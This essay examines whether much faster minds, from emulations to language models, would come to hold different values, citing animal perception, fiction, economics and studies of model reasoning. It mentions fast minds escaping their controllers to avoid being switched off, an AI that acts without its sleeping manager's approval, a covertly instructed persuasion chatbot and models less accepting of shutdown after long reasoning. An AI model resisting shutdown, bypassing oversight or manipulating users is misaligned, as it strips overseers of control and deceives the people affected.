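In a video for Big Think, Harris, the writer who worried about million-fold teenagers, imagined an AI no smarter than ten of the smartest people in a room, but working a billion times faster. Each time you stopped to think for a second, it would do 32 years of work. He called a conversation with it unimaginable.

Harris is surely right about the conversation, but the ten people would begin with parents, friends and human consciences. They would also have one another for company, so they might come to depend on us less. He went on to say that the danger depends on whether an AI's makers give it a lasting concern for what we want. His comparison shows why fast minds would be hard to talk to, but leaves open whether they would wish us well.

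William James thought it rash to deny that some animals experience time at a different speed from us. The nearest thing we have to a measurement is the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. Healy, McNally and colleagues compared this rate across 34 vertebrate species in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (2013). Small animals that burn energy quickly and live in bright light could generally see the fastest flicker. The rate is about 60 flashes a second for people, 14 for a European eel, 67 for a goldfish, 70 for a short-eared owl and 80 for a dog.

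If these figures measured the speed of a whole mind, a dog would see us move at three quarters of our normal speed. Dogs, short-eared owls and goldfish would all find us slightly slow, but only dogs are fond of us. People bred and raised them to be, which fits the idea that a mind's origin shapes its values more than its speed does. The speed differences here are too small to prove much.

Seeing quickly is also different from thinking quickly. *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, a review of the research, gives the fastest flashing that animals can detect as ranging from 0.57 flashes a second for a giant African snail to between 300 and 500 for a beetle, though the beetle's figure is doubtful. Graeme Ruxton, who worked on the vertebrate study, said in Trinity College Dublin's *Time is in the eye of the beholder* that "flies might not be deep thinkers" but can make good decisions very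 quickly. A fly's fast vision does not imply that it has more time than we do to consider its values.

We can also keep speed the same and change the kind of mind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts two documentaries about people who tried to befriend wild animals. Craig Foster dived every day to visit an octopus in a kelp forest, and she came to ride on his hand and sit on his chest. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Octopuses and bears live at roughly our own pace, so an animal doesn't need to be 10,000 times faster than a person to regard him as food.

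Robert Forward's novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980) describes a larger difference. Its aliens, the cheela, live on a neutron star, the tiny, dense remains of a dead star. They live about a million times faster than humans, the same pace as von Baer's forty-minute life. A human crew in orbit sends them an encyclopaedia. The cheela soon know more than the humans and begin to teach them, but lock up some of the knowledge so that people will have to make their own discoveries.

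In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the Ents look like trees and take three days over an urgent meeting. Two hobbits, who are quicker than Ents, mistake the Ent Treebeard for an old tree stump until he speaks to them. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, humanity discovers that much slower beings are running its world as a simulation, and secretly works to escape their control. The fast minds are humans, though cleverer on average than we are, and they turn on the slow ones because they don't want to be switched off.

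These stories can't tell us what would really happen, since the authors decided what everyone wanted. But they make it easier to see what the comparisons have in common:

| Comparison | What differs besides speed | How one side treats the other |
|---|---|---|
| People and plants | Brains, speech, shared history | Gardens, salads and biofuel |
| Speakers and people using devices | Very little | Some wait, some get bored |
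| Harris's ten thinkers and us | Little at first | He doesn't say |
| Dogs, owls, goldfish and people | Almost everything | Only dogs show much affection |
| An octopus or a bear and a person | Kind of mind, at a similar speed | One friendship, two deaths |
| Cheela and humans | Bodies and history | They exchange knowledge |
| Hobbits and Ents | Bodies and customs | They become friends |
| Simulated humans and their makers | Intelligence, and who controls the simulation | The fast side rebels |

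In the cases where we can see how one side treats the other, something other than speed mostly explains the treatment. Plants are the worst comparison in the table for judging the effect of speed, because they differ from us in so many other ways.

### The cost of waiting for an answer

A fast mind might leave us out even if it thought of us as people and felt neither contempt nor indifference towards us. One of Critch's readers pointed out that relying on human action will slow an AI down. AIs that find ways round people will therefore have an advantage over those that don't, and so will people who hand more of their decisions to AI.

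People who use speaking devices know what it is like to fall behind in a conversation. Clifton, in *Conversation Starters*, writes that while you are still building a sentence, "the room has moved three topics on". Even if nobody in the room dislikes him, he has no say in decisions they make before he finishes his sentence.

The obvious reply is that the others can wait. *Wait Time Dos and Donts* (2020), a handout from the communication software company AssistiveWare, cites a study by Hilary Johanna Mathis of young people who use communication devices. They took more turns and used more words when the other person paused for up to 45 seconds.

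A 45-second pause would last twelve and a half hours for a mind with s = 1,000, and fourteen years for one with s = 10,000,000. But as Cannell's readers noted, a program can stop running until the answer arrives. Language models already do this between messages, while the user is typing. A mind that wanted to keep busy could do something else and leave a simple program to listen for the reply.

Paying attention to slow people would also take little of a fast mind's time. At s = 1,000, one day for us is a thousand subjective days for the fast mind. It could record everything a person said and did that day and watch the recording at a natural pace in one of those thousand days, an average of less than a minute and a half per subjective day. Botanists do something similar when they film a climbing plant for a week and watch the footage in a minute.

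The main disadvantage for a fast mind is having to keep a decision open while it waits for a person. Suppose a company's AI runs at s = 1,000 and needs a manager to approve a contract, but she is asleep. Her eight hours of sleep are most of a subjective year for the AI. The AI could pause, but a rival company's AI that doesn't need approval may sign the contract before she wakes. Even if the first AI respects her as much as ever, her employer might decide that it should stop asking for her approval.

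A fast mind would also be tempted to guess. Listeners often finish a slow speaker's sentence, and a mind that knew the manager well could predict her answer instead of waiting for it. In Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn’t Wait*, a device user describes choosing to let AI suggest phrases to keep up, and accepts that it is fair to ask "whose words are these really". That user still decides what to say, whereas the manager may not find out until the morning that the fast mind has answered for her. It could correct a wrong guess once she replied, but only if it hadn't already acted on it in a way it couldn't undo.

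## Would a fast mind care less about next year?

An AI with s = 1,000 would wait most of a subjective year for its manager to wake up, and a thousand subjective years for a contract that pays out in twelve months. People rarely make sacrifices for anything a thousand years away. If fast minds treated their own distant future the same way, they might neglect pipes that will burst next winter, even if they wished us well.

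Economists measure this kind of impatience with a discount rate, the rate at which a benefit loses value to a mind as the wait for it grows. At 3 per cent a year, $1,000 is worth about $971 today if it arrives in a year, and about $500 if it arrives in 23 years.

### Whose year?

A discount rate needs a unit of time, and a fast mind has two to choose from. If it discounts at a rate r per subjective year, a benefit t clock years away keeps this share of its value:

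weight = 1 / (1 + r)^(s × t)

If it discounts by clock time, s drops out:

weight = 1 / (1 + r)^t

With r at 3 per cent, a benefit one clock year away comes out like this:

| Speedup factor (s) | Weight, discounting by subjective time | Weight, discounting by clock time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 5% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.000000000015% (1.5 × 10⁻¹³) | 97% |

The last figure in the middle column is absurdly small. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and a mind that discounted this way would not pay $20 today to receive all of it a year from now.

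We can't work out from human behaviour which unit people use, because both units give the same answer at s = 1. An emulation would probably use both. Its boredom, copied along with the rest of the brain, would build up in subjective time, because a program without access to a clock can track time only by counting its own steps. But an emulation could also read a calendar and plan for a date. Programmers who wrote a discount rate into an AI by hand could choose either unit.

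Two minds with the same formula can therefore behave very differently. Suppose the emulated mother discounts her own pleasures by 3 per cent per subjective year, and a bank offers her a bond that costs $1,000 and pays $1,050 in a calendar year. At s = 1 the payment is worth $1,019 to her, so she buys the bond. At s = 10 she would have to wait ten subjective years for the payment, which makes it worth only $781, so she doesn't. Her values haven't changed, although anyone watching her bank account might think she had become reckless. She feels the same as ever about a wait of one subjective year, and she would buy the bond again if someone moved her back to a slower chip.

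If the money is for her daughter, the mother has much less reason to refuse. The daughter lives at ordinary speed and will wait one year for it, however long the year seems to her mother. Someone who wants another person's happiness for its own sake has no obvious reason to value it less because the wait will bore her. So a very impatient fast mind could still give proper weight to what happens to other people next year.

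Whoever has to fix the problem needs to know whether a fast mind neglects the pipes because of its values or its circumstances, though the difference may not matter much from outside, since the ceiling leaks either way. A slower chip, or a discount rate tied to the calendar, would fix the mother's impatience, but neither would help with a mind that didn't care about the people downstairs.

### Would fast minds stay at home?

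Cannell, who expected fast minds in different cities to drift apart, also expected them to lose interest in space. He argued that an expedition to another star already costs far more than it could return, and that the same resources would do more good if spent on better computers. Each increase in thinking speed makes the journey seem longer, so a mind gives up more by waiting for it. Cannell concluded that advanced civilizations grow inwards, packing more thought into less space, and suggested that this might bear on why we see no sign of aliens.

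A trip to another star would seem discouragingly long to a fast mind. The nearest star beyond the sun is 4.2 light years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to reach it. At s = 1,000,000 that is 42 million subjective years, well over a hundred times as long as our species has existed. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, suggested that, "all else equal", space colonization would seem slower and more forbidding to fast uploads, his word at the time for emulations.

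Most of Cannell's readers thought all else would not be equal. One argued that a machine's natural discount rate depends on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can usefully predict, not on how fast it thinks. If a machine has a 3 per cent chance each clock year of being destroyed by fire, war or bankruptcy, it has a 97 per cent chance of seeing next year's reward, whatever its speed. At s = 1,000 the risk is only about 0.003 per cent per subjective year, so the fast machine has reason to be more patient than we are, measured in subjective time.

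This reply is weaker if thinking wears minds out. Hanson suspected that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, uploads might go mad or gradually lose the ability to learn. A mind with s = 1,000 that lasted 300 subjective years would wear out in less than four months of clock time, so it would have good reason not to save for next year.

A fast mind could also pause until next year, as it could while waiting for a letter or a manager. One reader remarked that anyone bored with watching a bullet cross a room could sleep for a few milliseconds. If the mind discounts by subjective time, pausing reduces the discount. A mind with s = 1,000 that runs for only 8.8 hours during the year waits one subjective year, so next year's reward keeps 97 per cent of its weight. If the mind pauses for the whole year, the reward keeps its full weight, but the mind would give up a thousand subjective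 years of thinking. A starship's crew would lose less by sleeping, since there is little to do on the way.

Other readers pointed out that Cannell needed nearly everyone to stay at home, because a single group that left could fill the rest of the galaxy. One imagined a separate culture on each of the Earth's 126 billion acres and doubted that every one of them would decline to go. Suppose there are a million groups, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaving. The chance that none leaves is

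(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 22,000. This calculation assumes that the groups decide independently. A world government that banned starships would spoil it, but Cannell thought such governments unlikely at high speeds, and his own argument that fast cultures drift apart makes independent decisions more likely.

An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible, and doesn't mind when they are made, has no discount rate, so it would send out ships however long they took. A reader made this point about expansionist goals in general. It is hard to answer because it shows that Cannell was assuming fast minds would have human impatience multiplied by a million.

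A mind too impatient for space travel would also be too impatient for Cannell's alternative, better computers, because they need factories, which take time to build. Cannell calculated that even if a new generation of hardware could somehow be produced in eight hours, minds running a billion times faster than ours would wait about a million subjective years for it.

Sandberg gives a better reason to expect fewer long projects. Fast change usually brings more uncertainty, and people reasonably give less weight to benefits that may never come. If technology, funding and risks all change before anyone can finish a railway or a settlement on another planet, fewer people will start one. Sandberg worries that fast computing could raise discount rates for human projects that can't go faster.

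A mind with no impatience can also have reason to postpone a project. Sandberg mentions the case of a long computation while computers are improving. If the job would take ten years on today's machine and speeds double every two years, someone who waits two years and buys a new machine finishes seven years from now. Waiting would be better for slow and fast minds alike, so a fast civilization might put off its starships for a long time while wanting to reach the stars as much as ever.

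### Borrowing from the slow

A fast mind would also earn less interest per subjective year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent per clock year, a mind with s = 10 earns about half a per cent per subjective year, and a mind with s = 1,000 earns about 0.005 per cent. Hanson noted that this would make investing less attractive "for a given set of values", meaning that the mind's circumstances change rather than its values.

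He also saw that interest rates might not stay at 5 per cent. If fast uploads could increase their wealth as quickly as they thought, market rates would rise with their speed, and slower people would be much more tempted to save. A borrower who discounts at 3 per cent per subjective year would be willing to pay up to 34 per cent interest per clock year at s = 10, and about 1,800 per cent at s = 100. A human who lent $1,000 for a year would get back $1,344 at the first rate and more than $19,000 at the second. Lending to fast minds might therefore make slower people rich, provided the borrowers could earn enough to pay and didn't default.

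Interest rates depend on more than impatience. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) separate two influences on real interest rates, which are rates after allowing for inflation. One is time discounting, including the chance of dying before the money arrives. The other is expected growth, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. In a simple version, the real rate is

r = ρ + g

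where ρ is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. With ρ at 1 per cent, an increase in growth from 2 to 30 per cent raises the real rate from 3 to 31 per cent. If everyone sped up and discounted by subjective time, the formula would become roughly r = sρ + g. High interest rates in a world of fast minds could therefore come from impatience, from growth or from both, and we couldn't tell which by looking at the rate.

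Hanson's later work suggests that an economy of emulations would grow very fast in calendar time but slowly in the emulations' subjective time. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he guessed that the economy would double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years today, and that a typical emulation would run 1,000 times as fast as a human (s = 1,000). A month at that speed is 83 subjective years. The economy would therefore grow about 4,000-fold in a calendar year but only about 0.8 per cent in a subjective year, well below the 4.7 per cent a year implied by his 15-year figure for today.

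In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects this growth to come mostly from stronger competition, the greater importance of computers and, above all, factories that can make workers as quickly as they make machines. Speed isn't the main cause, so an economy of emulations running at human speed could grow about as fast and therefore also have high interest rates.

An emulation that discounts at 3 per cent per subjective year would see little point in an investment that pays 0.8 per cent, so it would spend its money and end up poor. In his 1994 article, Hanson argued that because emulations pay for their own copies, selection would favour whichever values earned a family of copies the most in the long run. An emulation content to wait 83 subjective years to double its money could eventually afford more copies than one that wasn't. Final values themselves would change, at least in the population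 as a whole, and become more patient, whereas Cannell's picture of bored fast minds would lead us to expect less patience.

### A teacup on its way to the carpet

Speed would make other things less appealing besides waiting for money. The blogger Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which a man drops his teacup in front of a mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a human's. To that mind, the cup takes several hours to fall to the carpet, which is enough time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

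Bostrom writes that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, and could order a replacement before it landed. Several hours is a little too long. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would be about an hour and a quarter for that mind. The wait for the replacement would be far longer. With next-day delivery, it would last about 27 subjective years.

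Bostrom thought such a mind would prefer to work with digital objects, which can be faster than physical ones. A virtual teacup can fall as fast as its programmer likes, and a copy of it arrives almost immediately. But Hanson pointed out that ordinary computers would also seem slow to a fast upload, which would therefore use them less. A one-second computer calculation would feel like 17 minutes to a mind 1,000 times faster than a human's, so the mind might do more calculations itself.

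A fast mind that wanted a body would want a small one, because small limbs can move back and forth faster. Hanson calculated that a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could keep up with a brain running about 260 times faster than ours. It would use about 16 watts and glow. He imagined such people keeping the surroundings they already liked, living among tiny trees and houses under an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day.

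Fast minds would also prefer the company of other fast minds nearby. Sandberg points out that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with one another. Engineers already design software to send as few requests as possible to its slow parts. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would need to be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A signal takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back. Such a mind would experience this as a tenth of a second, which is about the longest delay people can overlook in conversation.

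Hanson expects emulations to settle into a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below, because people who often talk to one another need to think at similar rates. To an emulation one step faster, a five-second sentence would seem to last 40 seconds. Cities might divide into districts by speed. Faster emulations would tend to have higher status, partly because bosses would run faster than the people they manage, and this would create a class system. But Hanson expects others to trust a few slow emulations to take the long view and look after investments.

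An emulation could change class by renting different hardware, so the differences between classes may not be differences in values. Running twice as fast would cost about twice as much over a very wide range of speeds. If a manager with s = 4,000 lost her job and could afford only s = 500, she would probably put up with slower colleagues and take more interest in next year. She would still love the same people and might miss her old district.

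Status is harder to classify than a taste for small bodies or virtual teacups. People often want admiration for its own sake, and an emulation would inherit that desire. In Hanson's society, speed would determine whom emulations admired. They could keep human values and still come to look down on slow minds, including ours, by applying a very old value to a new kind of difference.

### How language models choose between sooner and later

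Researchers have asked language models to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, much as psychologists ask people. The models often appear to be more patient than we are. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard set of 27 such choices. Psychologists usually score it with a hyperbolic formula, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

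value = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

A higher k means a more impatient chooser. It was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models, which is three to eight times lower. Taken literally, these figures mean that a person would accept about $17 now instead of $100 in a year, while the models would require between $39 and $63.

The models' patience was not very stable. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the models reason step by step, one with 4 billion weights became less patient and one with 8 billion became more patient.

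The researchers also tested whether models could take a deadline into account. In 960 prompts, they offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline between one and five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options and almost not at all on the size of the reward. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to do this with a simple rule that stopped working at longer deadlines.

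*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between a smaller sum today and $25, $55 or $85 later. A consistent chooser should become more willing to wait as the extra money increases and the delay gets shorter. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't follow this pattern.

A model's apparent patience can also depend on who it is told to be. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, or to answer as a man, a woman, a finance minister, a person living through a disaster or an AI. They used the answers to calculate a discount factor, the share of its value that a delayed reward keeps, and compared the averages under the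 future-oriented and present-oriented instructions, which could differ by at most 0.33.

Only two models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, came close to following the instructions. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, and some models gave the same answer every time. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini favoured later rewards when they answered as a finance minister and sooner ones when they imagined a disaster. They also favoured later rewards when they answered as an AI. This need not mean that AI is naturally patient, because people have often written about AIs as calculating planners, and a model playing that part would be expected to choose the later reward.

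DeepSeek-Reasoner took more than 48 hours to answer fewer than 500 requests, or over six minutes each, while Grok-3-mini was much faster. Both models were future-oriented when answering as an AI, so nothing here suggests that the faster one was less willing to wait. But two models are too few to prove much, and some of DeepSeek's delay may have been time spent in a queue.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed a model's patience without making it run faster or slower. They added a set of numbers to Qwen3-4B's internal calculations partway through, which multiplied its odds of preferring a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4. Subtracting the numbers made it favor short-term answers more. The quality of its writing fell when the adjustment was too large.

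A language model's discounting probably comes from what people have written. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later, its choices closely fitted the kind of hyperbolic curve that psychologists use for people. The model had never waited for money itself, but it had read millions of pages by people who had. Answering in one second instead of fourteen also doesn't change the words "in twelve months" or make the hypothetical money arrive any later.

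A better test would make an AI agent wait. Researchers could give the agent a program that never finishes, run the agent at normal speed and in a fast mode, and let it check for a result as often as it liked. The agent would be measuring the delay in subjective time if both versions gave up after about the same number of checks, and in clock time if they gave up after about the same number of minutes.

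## Does longer thinking change what a mind values?

Speed mainly gives a mind more time to think when it isn't waiting for anything. Much of the dispute about a fast mind's values is therefore about what thinking does to values. A year at s = 1,000 would give the emulated mother a thousand years of thought. If thinking mostly helped her work out what she already cared about, she would become a wiser version of herself, but if thinking tends to replace old values with new ones, she could end up with values that nobody in her family shares.

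"More time to think" can mean running faster, thinking for longer or living through more experience. If a mother is considering her daughter's job abroad, running faster only brings her sooner to the answer she would have reached anyway. Thinking for longer means spending three subjective months on the question instead of three hours, so she would go over more arguments and might decide differently. Living through more experience means spending nineteen subjective years working, reading and falling out with friends before she comes back to the question.

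Developers can separately vary a language model's speed, how long it thinks, and how much experience it gains, by using a fast mode, a higher effort setting, or a long task on which the model keeps notes. The experiments below vary the length of thinking or the amount of experience, so they can't show what speed does by itself. They are relevant to how a fast mind might change by using its extra time.

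### Fred, the diamond and the banana

The best-known version of the hopeful view is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed that a future superintelligent AI should do what people would want after better thinking, instead of what they ask for. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

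Extrapolating a person's volition means predicting how their wishes would change as they learned and reflected. Extrapolated volition is coherent where many people's wishes, predicted this way, agree. The AI should therefore act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had developed further together.

Yudkowsky uses "thought faster" to mean thinking longer about one question, and also thinking smarter, rather than running at a higher speedup factor. His example is someone who plans to fetch a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With an extra week to think, the person would see a neater way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. This is a mild case, because the person still wants the banana and changes only the plan.

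In Yudkowsky's harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect the people Steve hurts, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his old plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

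In this case, further thought leads Fred to give up one desire because of another. We readily accept the result because we already disapprove of murder, but the same process can remove desires we approve of. Suppose the emulated mother believes that every child matters equally and hopes to become less biased. After enough reflection, she might decide that her special love for her own daughter is a prejudice and get rid of it. Her daughter would lose that love even though the mother had only followed her own ideals.

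Yudkowsky suggested measuring how far an extrapolated wish is from the person it is attributed to. At a short distance, the person would agree with the wish as soon as someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, after which the wish would seem obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. The further away the wish is, the less an AI should act on it, although a distant future self should keep a strong power to object. In his example, if there were an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't make us fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

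A real fast mind would not have this safeguard. It would act on the distant values even if its earlier self could not have understood them. It might also lack company. Yudkowsky says the extrapolation should not predict the person you would become by making decisions "alone in a padded cell", because we learn part of our kindness from other people. A single emulation running at s = 1,000 would be nearly as isolated, unless others ran alongside it.

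### Which book Fred reads first

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also contains the main objection to its own proposal. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we give him the years of education he would need to design a good AI. Yudkowsky accepts that versions of Fred who lived through slightly different histories would probably write different AIs. He calls this "spread" and wants an AI to leave options open where it is large.

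In nearly every case, thinking for longer might lead the same person to very different values depending on where he starts. If Fred would become one sort of person by reading a utilitarian philosopher first and another by starting in a monastery, then there is no single answer to what he would want if he thought for longer, and whoever chooses his starting point partly chooses his values.

A simple model shows how this could happen even to an honest thinker. Suppose the mother is weighing her daughter's wish to go abroad against her own wish to have her nearby, and begins with one thought on each side. A mind tends to return to what it has already dwelt on, so let each new thought resemble an earlier one chosen at random:

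chance the next thought favours going = thoughts so far that favour going ÷ all thoughts so far

Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. After a thousand thoughts, one more can move the balance by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the mother has made up her mind. But where she settles depends largely on luck in the first few thoughts. If we ran many copies of her, their final balances would spread evenly over the whole range, with as many between 10 and 20 per cent in favour of going as between 50 and 60.

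Suppose instead that her thoughts come from a fixed stock of reasons, 70 per cent of which favour going. Nearly every copy then settles close to 70 per cent, so more thinking does reveal the balance of her reasons. The mother couldn't tell which of the two cases she was in, because in both she would remember thinking hard and reaching a stable view. Her values stop changing in both cases, unlike values in the random-drift model, and a fast mind's values stop sooner by the clock.

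The way to tell them apart is to start several copies of a mind from the same state, give each the same facts in a different order, and see whether they end up agreeing. Nobody can do this with a person, but researchers can push people's judgments in one direction and check later whether they have come back. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated how wrong various actions were, then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their judgments and four with one that had no such instructions.

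The first chatbot made people stricter on some cases and more lenient on others, by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations. Two weeks later the shifts had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 standard deviations, while judgments of the cases discussed with the other chatbot hadn't changed. That looks more like the urn than the fixed stock of reasons, since a short conversation set the direction and two weeks of ordinary life didn't reverse it. But the sample was small, at 53 people, and they may not have thought about the cases again. Their views on how severely to punish the actions also stayed the same, which suggests that the chatbot's influence was not very deep.

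### Ten seconds to decide

Psychologists can vary how long people think more directly, by hurrying them. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, reported ten studies using games with real money and found that people who decided more quickly were more generous. If that is right, reflection makes people more selfish, and a mind with more time to reflect might become less kind.

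One of the studies used a game for four strangers. Each gets $4 and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and share it equally, so every dollar a player puts in brings that player back 50 cents:

payoff = $4 − own contribution + half of everyone's contributions

If all four players give their $4, each gets $8. If one player keeps the $4 while the others give theirs, that player ends up with $10 and the others with $6. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, and the rest had to wait at least ten seconds. Rand and colleagues thought that people make a habit of cooperating because daily life usually rewards it, but that those who stop to think notice that keeping the money earns them more in a one-off game with strangers.

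Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this study in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Rand advised them on the design. The result depended on whom they counted:

| Extra share of the money given under time pressure | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Counting everyone | 8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Counting only people who kept to the time rules | 15.31 points | 10.37 points |

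The apparent replication in the second row probably comes from the way players were excluded. That row leaves out the roughly 66 per cent of hurried players who took longer than ten seconds, and the 7.5 per cent of the others who answered too soon. Suppose that hurrying has no effect, and that half of people decide quickly and give 60 per cent while the other half decide slowly and give 40. Removing the slow deciders from the hurried group would raise its average from 50 to 60. The other group would keep both kinds and stay at 50, so the exclusions alone would create a ten-point gap.

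Counting everyone avoids this problem but can hide a real effect, because most of the players told to hurry missed the time limit. Any hidden effect would have to be modest, though. The laboratories found roughly no difference across everyone, but if time pressure had added ten points for the third of hurried players who met the limit and nothing for the others, that difference would have been a little over three points.

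Other experiments haven't settled the matter. *Is intuition really cooperative?* notes that none of the twelve earlier time-pressure studies by groups unconnected to Rand found more giving. Its own experiment had better checks that people kept to the time limit, and it did find more giving. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* found no significant effect. In most of these experiments, people could read the instructions for as long as they liked before the clock started. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* therefore put the time limit on the instruction screen, and its participants cooperated less when they had to rush.

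Even a clear result would be weak evidence about a thousand years of thought. A player who waits twenty seconds instead of ten may use the extra time to understand the rules. If she then keeps the $4, that may be because she has worked out what each choice does, not because she now cares more about the money or less about the strangers.

Ageing slows thinking over a much longer period. On simple timed tests, such as matching symbols to digits, people in their seventies typically take one and a half to two times as long as people in their twenties. In surveys that follow the same people for many years, values change slowly. Someone who cares more about adventure than her friends do at 40 will usually still do so at 50, although on average people care more about tradition and security, and less about excitement, as they get older. We can't attribute that shift to slower thinking, because older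 people also have more experience and fewer years ahead of them. The change in speed is also small, at most about one doubling, whereas going from normal speed to s = 1,000 takes about ten.

### When a language model thinks for longer

Researchers have much more control over how long a language model thinks. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave models a version of the four-player game in which they had to contribute everything or nothing. They compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer:

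| Model without reasoning, then with it | Contributed, out of 100 games | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off, then on | 99 | 93 |

These falls are large, but the first three rows each compare two models with different training, so their values could have differed before either started to think. Only the Claude row compares the same model with its reasoning switched off and on, and its fall is the smallest of the four.

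Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in a set number of steps. It contributed in 96 per cent of games when it answered directly and in 33 per cent when it took fifteen steps. Nearly all of the fall came by the fifth or sixth step, whereas we would expect a steadier decline if each step made the model a little less kind. GPT-4o wrote its own steps, and in one five-step example the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The model seems to have switched from treating the game as a question about sharing to treating it as a problem in economics.

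The selfish answers also earned fewer points over repeated play. When groups of four played ten rounds, the GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points and the o1 groups 740. A mind that kept thinking might notice this and start cooperating again.

In this study, o1 took an average of 25.9 seconds to answer and GPT-4o took 1.9, because o1 was doing more thinking. Someone who looked only at the response times might wrongly conclude that fast AIs are generous and slow ones selfish.

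Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, made a cleaner comparison with newer models. Each of five models judged 100 moral cases, three times with little or no reasoning and three times with more, using the same weights throughout. The models also named the ethical theory behind each judgment, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results:

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed | Ethical theories that changed |
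|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Very little changed. Even when the setting stayed the same, a model gave inconsistent verdicts across its three attempts on up to 7 of the 100 cases, and named different theories on 4 to 22. Much of the change in the table could therefore be random. When reasoning did make a difference, it changed the explanation more often than the verdict.

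Reasoning hardly changed how much the models agreed across all 100 cases. Agreement did rise on the 21 cases they had disagreed about when they answered immediately, from an average of 5.4 out of 10 pairs of models to 6.7. That rise fits the view that reflection reveals moral truths, but Madur chose those cases because the models had disagreed about them, so a second round of slightly random answers would tend to show more agreement even without reasoning.

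What a model thinks about seems to matter more than how long it thinks. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that judge an action to be wrong and then take it under pressure. Asking them to consider the stakes before acting brought their choices closer to their judgments, and did so more than an unrelated task of the same length. For one model, OLMo-3, thinking about the stakes lowered the probability of the wrong action by about 8 percentage points more than the unrelated task did. In most cases, the researchers had to cut off its reasoning at 512 tokens. When they let it run to 2,048 tokens on sixteen cases, the decision stayed the same in twelve and changed in the other four, sometimes toward the wrong action and sometimes away from it.

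These models already had a view but failed to act on it, so the thinking brought out an existing value instead of replacing it. Something similar might be true of Fred's hatred of Steve.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report the most worrying result in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They varied how long models could reason before saying how they would feel about things such as being unplugged to make way for a better assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60 per cent of its answers without long reasoning, and in 47 per cent with the longest reasoning. OpenAI's o3 rose from 72 to 76 per cent, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at about 71 or 72 per cent. On most of the other safety questions, longer reasoning made no clear difference to any model's answers.

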